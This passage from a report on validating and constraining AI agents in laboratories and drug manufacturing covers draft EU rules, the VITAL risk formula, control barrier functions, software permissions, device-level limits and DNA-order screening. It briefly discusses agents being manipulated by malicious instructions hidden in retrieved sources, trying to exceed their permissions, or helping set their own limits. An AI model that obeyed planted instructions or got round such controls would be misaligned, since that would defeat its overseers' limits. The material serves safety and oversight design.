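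Better reasons become clear when Drapeau tries to apply the draft's own rules to a language model. One is that the manufacturer can't show that the test data are independent. The developer trained the model on a huge collection of text that the manufacturer can't inspect, and that text may have included the test cases or documents very like them. If it did, a high score could reflect memory. The draft allows a partial remedy, which is to collect the test data after training has finished. The manufacturer could use only reports that its staff wrote after that date, as long as the developer disclosed the date and didn't update the model later.

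Many companies use a language model hosted by a vendor, which can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. A manufacturer using such a model may be unable to detect these changes, let alone control them. A contract for a fixed version would help, as would running the model on the manufacturer's own computers.

Explanations are harder to fix. If someone asks a language model why it classified a problem as minor, the model generates a plausible account that may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Drapeau thinks such an account can be worse than no explanation because it creates confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

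The confidence rule has a similar problem. A language model calculates how probable each next word is, not how likely a statement is to be true. A fluent but false statement can score highly, so a threshold that sends uncertain cases to a person may miss it. A contract or new test reports would not solve this, but a separate program could check some claims against the original records.

Drapeau notes that the draft never uses the word "agent". The exclusion would still cover most of the agents that companies now sell, because they rely on language models and may take different steps each time they run the same task.

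### After the consultation

The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page on a follow-up workshop, the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. EMA then invited experts to discuss what safeguards might make this acceptable. The workshop's first day, 30 June 2026, was an open session, and the drafting group met privately on 1 July to review the experts' contributions.

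EMA's questions for the experts show how much was still undecided. It asked how manufacturers should validate adaptive models, how reliably guardrails can catch fabricated data, and how to keep those guardrails effective after a model update. It also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether the safeguards might sometimes take so much effort that manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI at all.

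Drapeau doubts that regulators would hold a two-day workshop on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider, though he makes clear that this is his own reading. It seems reasonable, but the questions are also consistent with EMA relaxing the exclusion for some critical uses and keeping it for others.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Under the inspectors' work plan, a final text is due to reach the European Commission by the end of the year, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, list publication for early 2027. The exclusion is therefore only a proposal for now, but a manufacturer choosing equipment that will run for ten years would be wise to take it seriously.

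Drapeau suggests that we stop asking whether a language model can be validated in isolation. He compares the problem to a test that manufacturers of sterile drugs already use. Staff run the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the product, carrying out all their usual tasks, and the company then checks for contamination. A failure may come from the room, the equipment or somebody's technique, so the result applies to all of them together.

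In the same way, Drapeau would test a particular person using a particular version of an AI system for a particular task. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the combination. He would check whether the person can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, rather than whether they completed a course on AI. The person who signs would remain accountable. The FDA enforced this principle in April 2026 with a warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea.

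This is a good answer to the complaint that language models vary, since people vary too and manufacturers have found ways to manage it. It is a weaker answer to the problem of hidden errors, because staff who fill vials can see what they are doing, while a reviewer sees a finished document and may have no reliable record of how the system produced it.

### Validating an agent

An agent has more steps at which an error can go unnoticed. It may search for the wrong records, pass incomplete information to another agent or use a tool incorrectly, and still produce a sensible-looking report. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore propose validating the whole sequence of plans, searches, tool calls and hand-offs, as well as the final answer.

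A team mostly from AstraZeneca, the chip company NVIDIA and the clinical-research company IQVIA designed the VITAL framework for agents that help plan and run clinical trials. To develop it, the team reviewed 113 sources, compared existing standards and interviewed 18 specialists. An operator using VITAL first defines the context of use and rates the risk. The operator then puts basic controls in place, such as restricted permissions and complete logs, before testing the agent's behaviour and documenting the evidence.

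The risk rating starts with a score from 1 to 10 for autonomy. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one that recommends an action gets 5, and one that carries out pre-approved actions gets 7. The operator then multiplies the score by three other numbers:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

The first two multipliers run from 1 to 1.5, and are higher when mistakes are hard to undo or the agent's reasoning is hard to follow. The multiplier for patient impact can be as high as 3. A total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

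An agent that plans and carries out its own steps towards a goal starts with a risk score of 8. If its work is easy to undo and follow, and can't affect patients, the score stays at 8, which counts as moderate risk. An otherwise identical agent that took part in direct patient care would score 24. That score alone would make it very high risk, but a separate rule would classify it as critical because it can act by itself and directly affects patients.

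Burugupalli and colleagues chose the multipliers for illustration, and the choice matters. They applied the formula to two existing AstraZeneca systems, one for disease and treatment analysis and the other for choosing trial sites, and to two hypothetical systems. They then repeated the calculation with smaller multipliers.

| Task | Original score | Score with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|
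| Analysing diseases and treatments | 10.0 (high) | 8.8 (moderate) |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9 (moderate) | 6.1 (moderate) |
| Rescuing slow recruitment | 11.7 (high) | 8.0 (moderate) |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4 (very high) | 17.6 (high) |

Three of the four systems moved down a category. The ratings are useful for comparing very different systems, but an operator who wanted to do less testing could adjust the numbers to allow it. Burugupalli and colleagues expect each organisation to set its own numbers, so it is important that someone outside the project team sets them.

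The behavioural tests cover five areas. They were written for clinical trials, but the failures in the AutoDNA and GPT-5 experiments fit them well:

- **Reasoning and planning:** whether the agent breaks the goal into sensible steps in the right order, without gaps such as AutoDNA's missing reagent transfer.
- **Tool use:** whether each command is correct and authorised. GPT-5's thousandfold conversion error would belong here.
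- **Retrieval:** whether the agent finds relevant information in approved sources and resists malicious instructions hidden in them.
- **Coordination:** whether agents pass complete and genuine information to one another.
- **Interaction with people:** whether approval, pause and stop controls still work throughout a long run.

Testers would run the same task repeatedly, because an agent may take a different route each time. They would also remove data, supply conflicting records and try to get the agent to exceed its permissions. When there is no correct answer to compare with, experts would judge the result.

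The last of the five areas matters most to the dispute about oversight. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that the operator has to test, like any other part of the system. They rate the agent's risk before taking human review into account, so an operator can't get a lower initial rating just by adding a reviewer who may notice nothing. In the FDA's vial example, by contrast, sample measurements lower the model risk from the start. Measuring liquid in a vial is a more dependable check than reading an agent's report, so both approaches may be right for their own examples.

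A review works only if the reviewer has enough information to recognise the problem, the authority to stop the agent, and time to act before harm occurs. Someone who sees only the final report may be unable to tell that the agent skipped a source at the start. A reviewer who approves the plan may have little control over what the agent does later. Osprey's extra approval just before the accelerator's magnets move is one way to deal with this.

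An operator could test the approval step by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they miss most of the errors, approval offers little protection, however senior the reviewers are. If they stop most of them, supporters of approving every experiment would have evidence that approval works in that laboratory.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks that a model's validators should generally be people who neither develop nor use it, with enough expertise and influence to challenge the developers and get changes made. The guidance predates language-model agents, but its principle of independence applies easily to them and goes further than Annex 22's separation of test data from development staff. Excluding users matters because a scientist whose project depends on an agent has an obvious reason to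 approve it.

Nobody yet knows how well VITAL works. Burugupalli and colleagues report risk scores and describe the tests they would run, but they don't report how many failures those tests detect. They plan to try the framework on three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA over 12 to 18 months to see whether independent assessors give the same ratings, how many known types of failure the tests detect, and how long validation takes compared with current practice. They also suggest changing the agents' set-up without telling assessors which changes should matter, to check whether the framework distinguishes important changes from trivial ones.

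That last experiment would address the main practical difficulty with this position, which is how often a research laboratory would have to revalidate its system. Under VITAL, a material change to the model, prompts, data sources, tools or permissions calls for revalidation. The new tools that GPT-5 received for its fourth round of experiments would have required it. A factory that makes the same medicine for years can stop and retest after changes like these, but a research laboratory makes them all the time, often because of what the previous experiment showed.

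## The case for limits that the agent cannot change

A research laboratory may change its model, prompts and tools every few weeks, but it can leave the part of the system that blocks dangerous commands unchanged. People who favour this approach expect agents to keep making mistakes, including in plans that look sensible to an expert, so they would put separate machinery between the agent and the equipment. This machinery only has to check whether the next action would take the laboratory outside limits that people have set, and block the action if so. It doesn't need to understand the experiment.

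If the limits hold whatever commands the agent sends, a new model can't heat a reactor any further than the old one could, so the operator has less to revalidate after each change. Limits also work overnight and act faster than any supervisor can. *Safe-SDL* describes flash Joule heating, which takes a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so the experiment would be over before anyone could press a stop button.

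Operators can limit what the equipment does, what the agent has permission to use, and which materials and outside services it can obtain.

### Operating limits as constraints

Engineers first used operating limits for self-driving vehicles, where the limits might confine a car to certain roads and weather. To apply the idea to a laboratory, *Safe-SDL* starts with the laboratory's state, a list of every quantity that matters for safety. This includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms, the amount and location of each chemical, and how far the procedure has got. Each limit is then a function of the state, x, that must never rise above zero:

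c(x) ≤ 0

For a reactor that must not exceed 80 °C, the function is the temperature minus 80. At 74 °C it equals −6, which is allowed, and at 83 °C it equals 3, which is not. Other functions express requirements that incompatible chemicals stay apart, that a robot arm stay out of a space where another machine is working, or that a step not start before the one it depends on. An operator can write legal rules, such as a fire code's cap on stored chemicals, in the same form. The laboratory is within its operating limits only while it satisfies all of these constraints.

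Checking only the present state isn't enough, though. A reactor at 79.9 °C is within its 80 °C limit, but if it is heating quickly, it may be too late to keep it from exceeding that limit. The controller has to slow the heating well before the temperature gets that close.

### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function measures the safety margin, and the controller uses it to restrict how fast the margin may shrink. In the reactor example, the margin h is 80 minus the current temperature T. A common form of the rule is:

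rate at which the margin shrinks ≤ γ × h

Here γ (gamma) is a rate constant that engineers choose. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so for this reactor the rule becomes:

temperature rise per minute ≤ γ × (80 − T)

Suppose the reactor is at 74 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 6 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 °C a minute. If the agent sets a rate of 2 °C a minute, the controller reduces it to 0.6, but it leaves a rate of 0.4 unchanged.

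The allowance gets smaller as the reactor warms:

| Temperature | Margin | What a request for 2 °C a minute becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 20 °C | 2.0 °C a minute (unchanged) |
| 70 °C | 10 °C | 1.0 °C a minute |
| 74 °C | 6 °C | 0.6 °C a minute |
| 77 °C | 3 °C | 0.3 °C a minute |
| 79 °C | 1 °C | 0.1 °C a minute |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | 0 |

A reactor that starts at 74 °C and always heats as fast as the rule allows will reach about 77.8 °C after ten minutes and 79.7 °C after thirty. Its temperature keeps getting closer to 80 °C without passing it.

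With γ at 0.5, the reactor at 74 °C could warm by 3 °C a minute. The controller would let the agent's request through unchanged, but would have to slow the warming more sharply later. A lower value gives gentler control but slows the experiment. *Safe-SDL* advises engineers to choose a value that the heaters and coolers can keep up with.

Real reactors also change temperature without any command, because reactions release heat. The full method therefore uses an equation with two parts:

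rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

The first part, f(x), is what the laboratory does by itself. In the second part, u is the command and g(x) is how strongly the command affects the state. If the reaction alone is warming the reactor by 0.5 °C a minute at 74 °C, the heater may add only 0.1 °C a minute. When there are several limits, the controller looks for the command that satisfies all of them and is closest to the agent's request.

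If the reaction alone adds 1 °C a minute, the controller has to cool the reactor by at least 0.4 °C a minute. If the cooler can manage only 0.2, no safe command exists. The mathematical guarantee applies only where the equipment is powerful enough to make the correction, so a reaction too violent for the cooler has to be prevented from starting.

### Checking an action before it happens

For this purpose, *Safe-SDL* borrows an idea from databases, in which a bank transfer either goes through completely or doesn't happen at all. Each physical operation follows six steps:

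1. **Request.** The agent states the change it wants, and the system logs the request along with the agent's reasoning.
2. **Lock.** The system reserves the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Simulate.** The system tries the change in a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory that it keeps up to date with sensor data. The simulation covers the whole path to the new state, because a reaction can overheat on its way to a safe temperature.
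4. **Test.** The system compares the simulated path with the operating limits and allows for uncertainty in the model.
5. **Execute.** If the test succeeds, the system sends the commands to the equipment. It stops automatically if the sensor readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. **Confirm.** The system checks that the laboratory has reached the intended state, then releases the equipment.

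*Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an agent planned to add all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. A simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor could handle, so the system rejected the command before any catalyst moved. It then prompted the agent to try a slower addition. The agent proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this plan passed.

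The comparison with databases no longer applies once the physical work begins, because nobody can take a partly added dose of catalyst back out of a reactor the way a bank can cancel a half-finished transfer. Stopping has to mean moving to a safe condition, such as full cooling, and the simulation has to catch any problem that cooling couldn't fix.

Where the checks run also matters. *Safe-SDL* puts the final decision in a small program called a safety kernel, separate from the agent, and runs the control barrier functions on dedicated hardware. Because these parts are small, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the parts follow a rule in every situation the engineers' model covers. Safe-ROS, a design for robots in dangerous settings, uses this method for rules such as stopping within a set time when an obstacle comes too close.

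Such proofs usually cover only a small fraction of the code. Sensor drivers and network connections still depend on ordinary testing, and a perfect safety kernel can't help if the driver gives it the wrong temperature. This is why pressure vessels also have relief valves and rupture discs, which release pressure without any software.

### What limits on equipment miss

The controller can only protect against hazards included in the state. A reactor can stay below 80 °C while filling the room with toxic gas, and without a gas sensor, the system will report normal operation. Mitchell and colleagues' objection that safeguards cover only what their designers thought of applies here too, although a temperature limit does protect against unforeseen causes of overheating.

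Measurements can also mislead. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The instrument couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, and the laboratory addressed the problem by adding a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass.

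Simulations are least reliable for new reactions, which are the ones researchers most want to run. A model that predicts heat well for familiar reactions may predict it badly for one that nobody has tried. Operators can assume the worst case and start with small quantities or low temperatures, but this slows the work and still requires someone to judge what the worst case is.

Slow sensors can make the control barrier function fail even when the mathematics is right. Suppose the thermometer in the example reports five minutes late and the reactor has been warming by 1 °C a minute. The controller reads 74 °C and allows a rise of 0.6 °C a minute, but the reactor is already at 79 °C, where it should allow only 0.1 °C a minute. If the agent keeps heating as fast as the controller allows, the reactor will pass 80 °C two minutes later, while the controller still calculates a margin of 4 °C. Engineers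 can include the delay in their equations or set the limit some way below the dangerous temperature.

These limits do little to improve the science. A temperature or pressure limit would not have stopped the plate in the GPT-5 campaign that received almost nothing but two sugars, because that plate was safe even though it was scientifically worthless.

Fixed limits also restrict discovery, because they keep a laboratory in conditions that people already understand, and a promising result may lie outside them. One response is to widen the limits as the system builds up a record of safe operation, which requires deciding how long that record should be.

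There is still little evidence for the complete design. *Safe-SDL* proposes useful measures, including accidents per operating hour and the share of safe actions that the system wrongly blocks, but gives no figures for either. It relies on case studies of existing systems and leaves deployment results to a later version. The mathematics shows that a limit will hold if the assumptions are true, but operators will need incident records to find out how often they are true in a working laboratory.

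### Permissions for a chemistry agent

An agent can waste a scarce sample or interrupt a colleague's measurement without breaking any physical limit. Permissions deal with this by restricting which instruments, methods and samples the agent may use, and how much.

A team at the University of Toronto has tried this on a working instrument. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose and interpreted measurements in a search for a better way to make a dye. People prepared a plate by hand with four controls and 24 reactions, which tested six oxidant systems in four amounts each. The agent then submitted samples to an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the molecules by mass.

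Before the campaign started, a researcher had to approve its goal, the measure of success, the method, the volume of each injection, the maximum number of injections and the wells that the agent could use. This approval gate covered the whole campaign, so the agent could then choose one measurement after another without asking. The software enforced what the researcher had approved.

The researcher kept several other controls. The researcher could turn off the agent's permission to act at any time, using a separate switch. An emergency stop would block all further submissions until a person released it. The agent could not approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

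Software on the laboratory server checked each request against the approved campaign, and the database service checked that the sample existed. A program on the instrument's computer then checked that the method was on an approved list and that nobody else was using the instrument. The agent had no direct connection to the instrument that would bypass these checks.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the checks blocked or deferred 12 requests. Three repeated an identical call, and three were for wells already in the queue. Two tried to create a campaign that already existed, two conflicted with another session on the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. In the last, the agent requested an injection before the researcher had switched on permission. The software refused, and the agent posted the request for the researcher to consider.

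No submission used an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit. In the longest gap between messages from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Its ranking of the oxidants matched one from conventional analysis of the same data, and chemists agreed with its interpretation of the measurements.

This is good evidence that permissions can handle an agent's everyday mistakes without someone watching all night. It is much weaker evidence that they can prevent dangerous actions, because all 12 refusals concerned scheduling, duplicates or missing permission, and nobody tried to make the agent get around the checks. Liu and colleagues also report that nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. The stop was designed not to interrupt an injection that was already running. That is acceptable when the injection is a fifth of a microlitre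 of a dye mixture, but a furnace would need a stop that cuts the power.

The campaign also exposed a gap in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without a new approval. The agent hadn't changed its own limit, but the change still bypassed the process meant to protect that limit. Manufacturers use change control to prevent this, and a laboratory could do the same by making the software reject any edit that lacks a recorded approval.

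The campaign used 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But another 12 injections did not count towards either limit, because 11 took place before the campaign's approval and one was a blank run to develop the method. The permission switch allowed the agent to submit single injections without an approved campaign. This hardly matters for a cheap measurement, but if each run used up a patient's tissue sample, the operator would want one limit that covered every run.

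The agent could still find the best condition under a fairly tight limit on injections. To test its choices, Liu and colleagues ran it again on a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurements, with limits from 1 to 28 injections. It found the best condition in every run with a limit of 8 or more, in two of three runs with a limit of 4, and in none with a limit of 1 or 2. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

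When the agent had enough injections to measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only on its 21st injection. This was a single run, so it may mean little, but a limit may lead an agent to choose its experiments more carefully. The test used one plate and one model, Claude Opus 5, and did not compare the agent with standard optimisation software, which might have done as well for less money.

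A larger weakness is that the checks don't assess chemical hazards. A hazardous reaction would pass all of them if it used an approved method and a permitted well. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the campaign. That could help, but it would make safety depend partly on another AI system's judgement. *Safe-SDL* proposes limits on temperature, pressure and chemical stocks, which would be a useful addition because they don't depend on an agent recognising the hazard.

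### Safety limits in the Model Hardware Standard

Every laboratory that wants enforced limits currently has to build them for its own mix of machines. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic released to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, could make this easier. It provides a common driver (the software that translates between a computer and a device), so an agent can use the same simple commands, such as "read" and "write", to get a temperature from one machine and set a temperature on another.

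The driver also holds information that might otherwise be in a paper manual or a technician's head, such as the weight of a robot arm. A user writes this information in ordinary language, or answers questions from an agent that writes it down. The driver then produces a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles.

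Putting limits close to the device makes sense because the agent doesn't always supervise each movement. For long or fast tasks, it can write a program that sends a series of commands automatically. In one test, Claude worked out how to align a laser by making adjustments and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script to do the whole alignment in a single run. A limit in the device's driver could still block a bad command while that script ran.

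The limits are only as reliable as the description they are based on. If a user forgets that a robot arm can reach the next bench, the reference file will omit that too. Letting an agent run the interview saves time, but a person who knows the machine should check the resulting numbers and lock them, because otherwise the agent will have helped set its own limits.

Anthropic acknowledges that experts still need to oversee Claude's reasoning about physical space. At the drug company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused errors in a protein test. Limits on speed or temperature would not have corrected Claude's mistake.

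The early results are mostly about convenience and performance. For example, a Carnegie Mellon team ran a series of drug-dose experiments about three times faster than before. Anthropic doesn't report how often the driver blocked an unsafe command, or whether anyone tried to get past it. The company is still developing a plan for physical safety and working with its partners on safety evaluations. It says it will publish findings when it makes the standard open source.

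According to The Next Web, the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and an independent body will have to assess some of them. A fixed speed limit is not AI, so manufacturers may have a practical reason to keep the part that enforces safety simple and separate from the model.

### Screening DNA orders

An agent that designs something dangerous still needs materials, and usually has to get them from a company that can refuse. This makes suppliers a useful place for a limit. Their checks don't depend on which model the laboratory uses or whether the laboratory's own controls work.

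Companies that make synthetic DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the process from the point of view of a DNA-company executive. The supplier first looks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, staff investigate who the customer is, where they work and what they intend to do, then decide whether to make the order. Many legitimate scientists study dangerous organisms, so a match doesn't prove bad intent.

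Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening procedure based on US government guidance. But membership is voluntary, and screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away. Gammack worries that companies that skip screening may win the business, so he and other suppliers are asking the government to regulate their industry.

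On 5 November 2026, the US government made part of the system compulsory. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report from *Science* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from officially approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they should all be in force by about mid-October 2027.

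Congress has not yet extended the new U.S. DNA screening policy beyond federal grantees. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable for federally funded science and urges legislators to extend it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would do so. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January.

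The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test biosecurity tools. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* says that suppliers would face random tests in which people challenge their screening, and could lose their certification if they didn't comply. The tests are important because a company can have a screening policy and still apply it badly.

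### Screening chemicals and cloud-laboratory customers

Drug-control laws and fire codes already restrict some chemicals a laboratory may buy or store, whether a person or an agent requests them. Operators can add their own checks. *Safe-SDL* describes ChemCrow, an AI chemistry system that compares a requested compound with lists of controlled substances and weapons precursors before it plans a synthesis. ChemCrow also checks for explosion hazards.

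An operator can go further and give the safety kernel a list of permitted materials, so that the system refuses everything else. This would work even if someone had manipulated the model into ignoring its training. In the GPT-5 campaign, someone would have had to add each newly suggested reagent to the list, which seems like little extra work.

Some cloud laboratories already check what customers submit. Emerald Cloud Lab, for example, authenticates its users and compares their commands with the experiments it has authorised, according to *Safe-SDL*. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* proposes that such services aim, from the day they open, to have staff or software review every submission covered by the safety rules and to keep a complete audit trail. It also warns against blanket restrictions, which would take access away from the smaller institutions that benefit most from renting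 equipment.

The US rules in late November 2026 therefore varied a lot with what was being supplied and to whom:

| What the supplier or laboratory checks | Status |
|---|---|
| DNA orders from federally funded researchers | Mandatory, with the rules taking effect in stages |
| DNA orders from other customers | Voluntary at federal level; the Senate bill would make screening mandatory |
| Controlled chemicals | Existing drug-control laws apply; extra checks in an agent's software are voluntary |
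| Cloud-laboratory customers and their experiments | Mostly up to the laboratory, apart from existing laws on particular materials |

### Objections to screening

Some biosecurity experts welcome the November policy but think it covers too little. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that it would make misuse harder but does not cover researchers without federal money. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening everyone. This is plausible, because a company that has already paid for a screening system may find it simpler to screen every order.

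Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the United States. It also focuses on synthetic DNA, which is only one of the materials and methods that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because these would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the US policy may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening so that they can keep selling to American customers. The Senate bill would strengthen this incentive because it would apply to every company that sells to US customers, as AEI, a Washington think tank, explains. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins also warns that rules could become outdated or that regulated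 companies could gain too much influence over them. The second risk deserves attention when suppliers are among the main supporters of regulation.

Another difficulty is deciding what the screening should look for. Most systems compare an order with known threats, and Gammack wants better technology as well as a legal duty to use it. A lawyer in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a federal standard that was due to expand on 13 October. Suppliers would have to consider what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles something on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance on how to comply, which makes it hard to hold suppliers to the standard.

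Enforcement also needs money and staff. The government gave much of the work to NIST, but Drew Endy of Stanford University said it was uncertain whether the agency would get enough funding to do so much so quickly. Esvelt expects university biosafety officers to have much more work, and they may be asked to review agents' experiments at the same time.

Supporters of screening know that scientists will accept it only if it is quick and cheap. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. By then, it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and without much trouble. Autonomous laboratories will make that last goal harder to meet. A two-day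 delay while a supplier asks about a sequence is manageable for a person who orders DNA once a month, but an agent that needs new DNA after every round of experiments would have to leave its robots idle each time.

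## The case for lighter requirements

People who want lighter requirements complain mainly that requirements leave robots idle. They argue that most automated experiments can do little harm, while every approval, test and form takes time from expensive machines and from people waiting for the results. Few people make this whole argument. Most who make part of it are calling for faster science, and some of them also want more oversight.

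### Instruments that outrun people

In November 2024, materials scientists, chemists and computing experts met in Denver to discuss self-driving laboratories. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* that LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California, can now produce in 30 seconds the data that used to take an hour, but that operators still need minutes to adjust the settings for the next measurement.

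If an operator takes three minutes between runs, the laser was idle about 5% of the time when runs lasted an hour. With 30-second runs, it is idle about 86% of the time, and requiring approval before each run would increase that share. The Department of Energy's *Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories* also treats the "human-driven experimental process" as a bottleneck that wastes national facilities. It praises BacterAI, a system for studying how microbes grow, for issuing new experiments "in minutes rather than days".

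This is a strong argument against having a person approve every run on a fast instrument, but a weaker one against having them approve whole plans. One ten-minute approval for a hundred of those 30-second runs would add ten minutes to 50 minutes of measurement. The argument hardly applies to validation, which happens before the work starts, or to limits that the equipment enforces automatically.

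Many laboratories also work much more slowly than an X-ray laser. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making and purifying a material can take hours and testing its stability can take years. A reviewer in such a laboratory has plenty of time to read the next plan, at least during the working day.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still want human oversight of critical safety decisions, and their panellists warned that hasty automation could lead to systematic errors.

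### Ordinary safety rules

A laboratory that heats solvents must already follow rules on fire, storage and waste, whether a person or an agent designed the experiment. Canty and colleagues treat self-driving laboratories as subject to these rules and compare how easily large and small ones could meet them. A large shared facility may find certification easier, but it needs more certificates or higher-grade ones. A small laboratory needs only the certificates for its own work but may struggle to install the required protections.

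New requirements could widen that gap. Suppose validating an agent costs $200,000. A facility that runs 10,000 experiments would pay $20 per experiment, while a university group that runs 200 would pay $1,000. Canty and colleagues worry about a few privileged facilities having these laboratories to themselves, though they don't make this calculation.

It is harder to show that most automated experiments are low-hazard. The AutoDNA and GPT-5 campaigns were, but Canty and colleagues note that some laboratories limit what their systems do to reduce risk. A good safety record under those conditions is weak evidence of what would happen if the laboratories became less cautious.

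Ordinary rules also rely on somebody knowing what is in the flask. Training staff in the hazards of each chemical protects them less if an agent chooses a new combination overnight and a technician finds it in the morning.

### The cost of delay

Delay can harm people too. Garimella, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, argue that faster discovery could solve some of society's biggest problems "decades sooner". They advise the US Department of Energy and want AI to bring fusion power forward by five years. Their plan for magnet research aims to cut the number of experiments tenfold and reach 75% autonomy in routine experimental cycles.

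Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has made a similar argument about medicines. He said that new drug approvals had "flatlined or declined" and presented the government's AI programme as a remedy (*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI-Powered Genesis Mission for Scientific Research*).

Delays could lead to many deaths. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, about 27 more people die for each day it is delayed. These deaths are easier to overlook than a laboratory fire, which makes the news, because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier drug would have saved.

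But delaying an experiment delays a drug only if later work has to wait for that experiment, and most experiments don't lead to a drug. Mistakes also cause delays. A team that spends six months on the wrong compound because of a false result loses as much time as about ninety two-day reviews would take.

People who want faster biology can also want checks that work. Garimella and colleagues mostly ask for better computers, data and laboratories, but they also call for transparency and accountability. One of them, Drew Endy, had questioned whether NIST would get enough money for its work on DNA screening.

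### Rules for software that stays the same

Some of the most capable systems are useful because they change. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes planned agents that will adapt to different instruments and layouts and keep improving through simulation. This should make experiments much quicker to set up at a new site. A rule that allowed only unchanging software would prohibit the adaptation that makes these agents worth building.

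The EU's draft Annex 22 contains such a rule for critical uses in drug manufacturing, although responses to its consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The US Department of Energy wants almost the opposite for research, and lists the availability of "non-deterministic AI-driven control tools" among the limits on the pace of discovery.

Drapeau's comparison with potency tests supports this argument, but the combined test he proposes for a language model and its user could be quite demanding.

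Annex 22 wouldn't apply to ordinary research, so the worry is that other regulators might copy it. As a compromise, a laboratory could freeze its agent during a campaign, let a copy learn in simulation, and test the new version before giving it control of any equipment. That would preserve much of the benefit of learning, except in experiments where the agent has to adapt partway through.

### What the Genesis Mission requires

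The Genesis Mission is the US government's programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order requires the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and tools for autonomous experiments.

A year into the Genesis Mission, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

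The order sets detailed security requirements. The Secretary must protect classified information, meet cybersecurity standards and set up strict vetting of users. The Secretary also had 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review federal robotic laboratories that could carry out AI-directed experiments, along with the "technical and operational standards needed".

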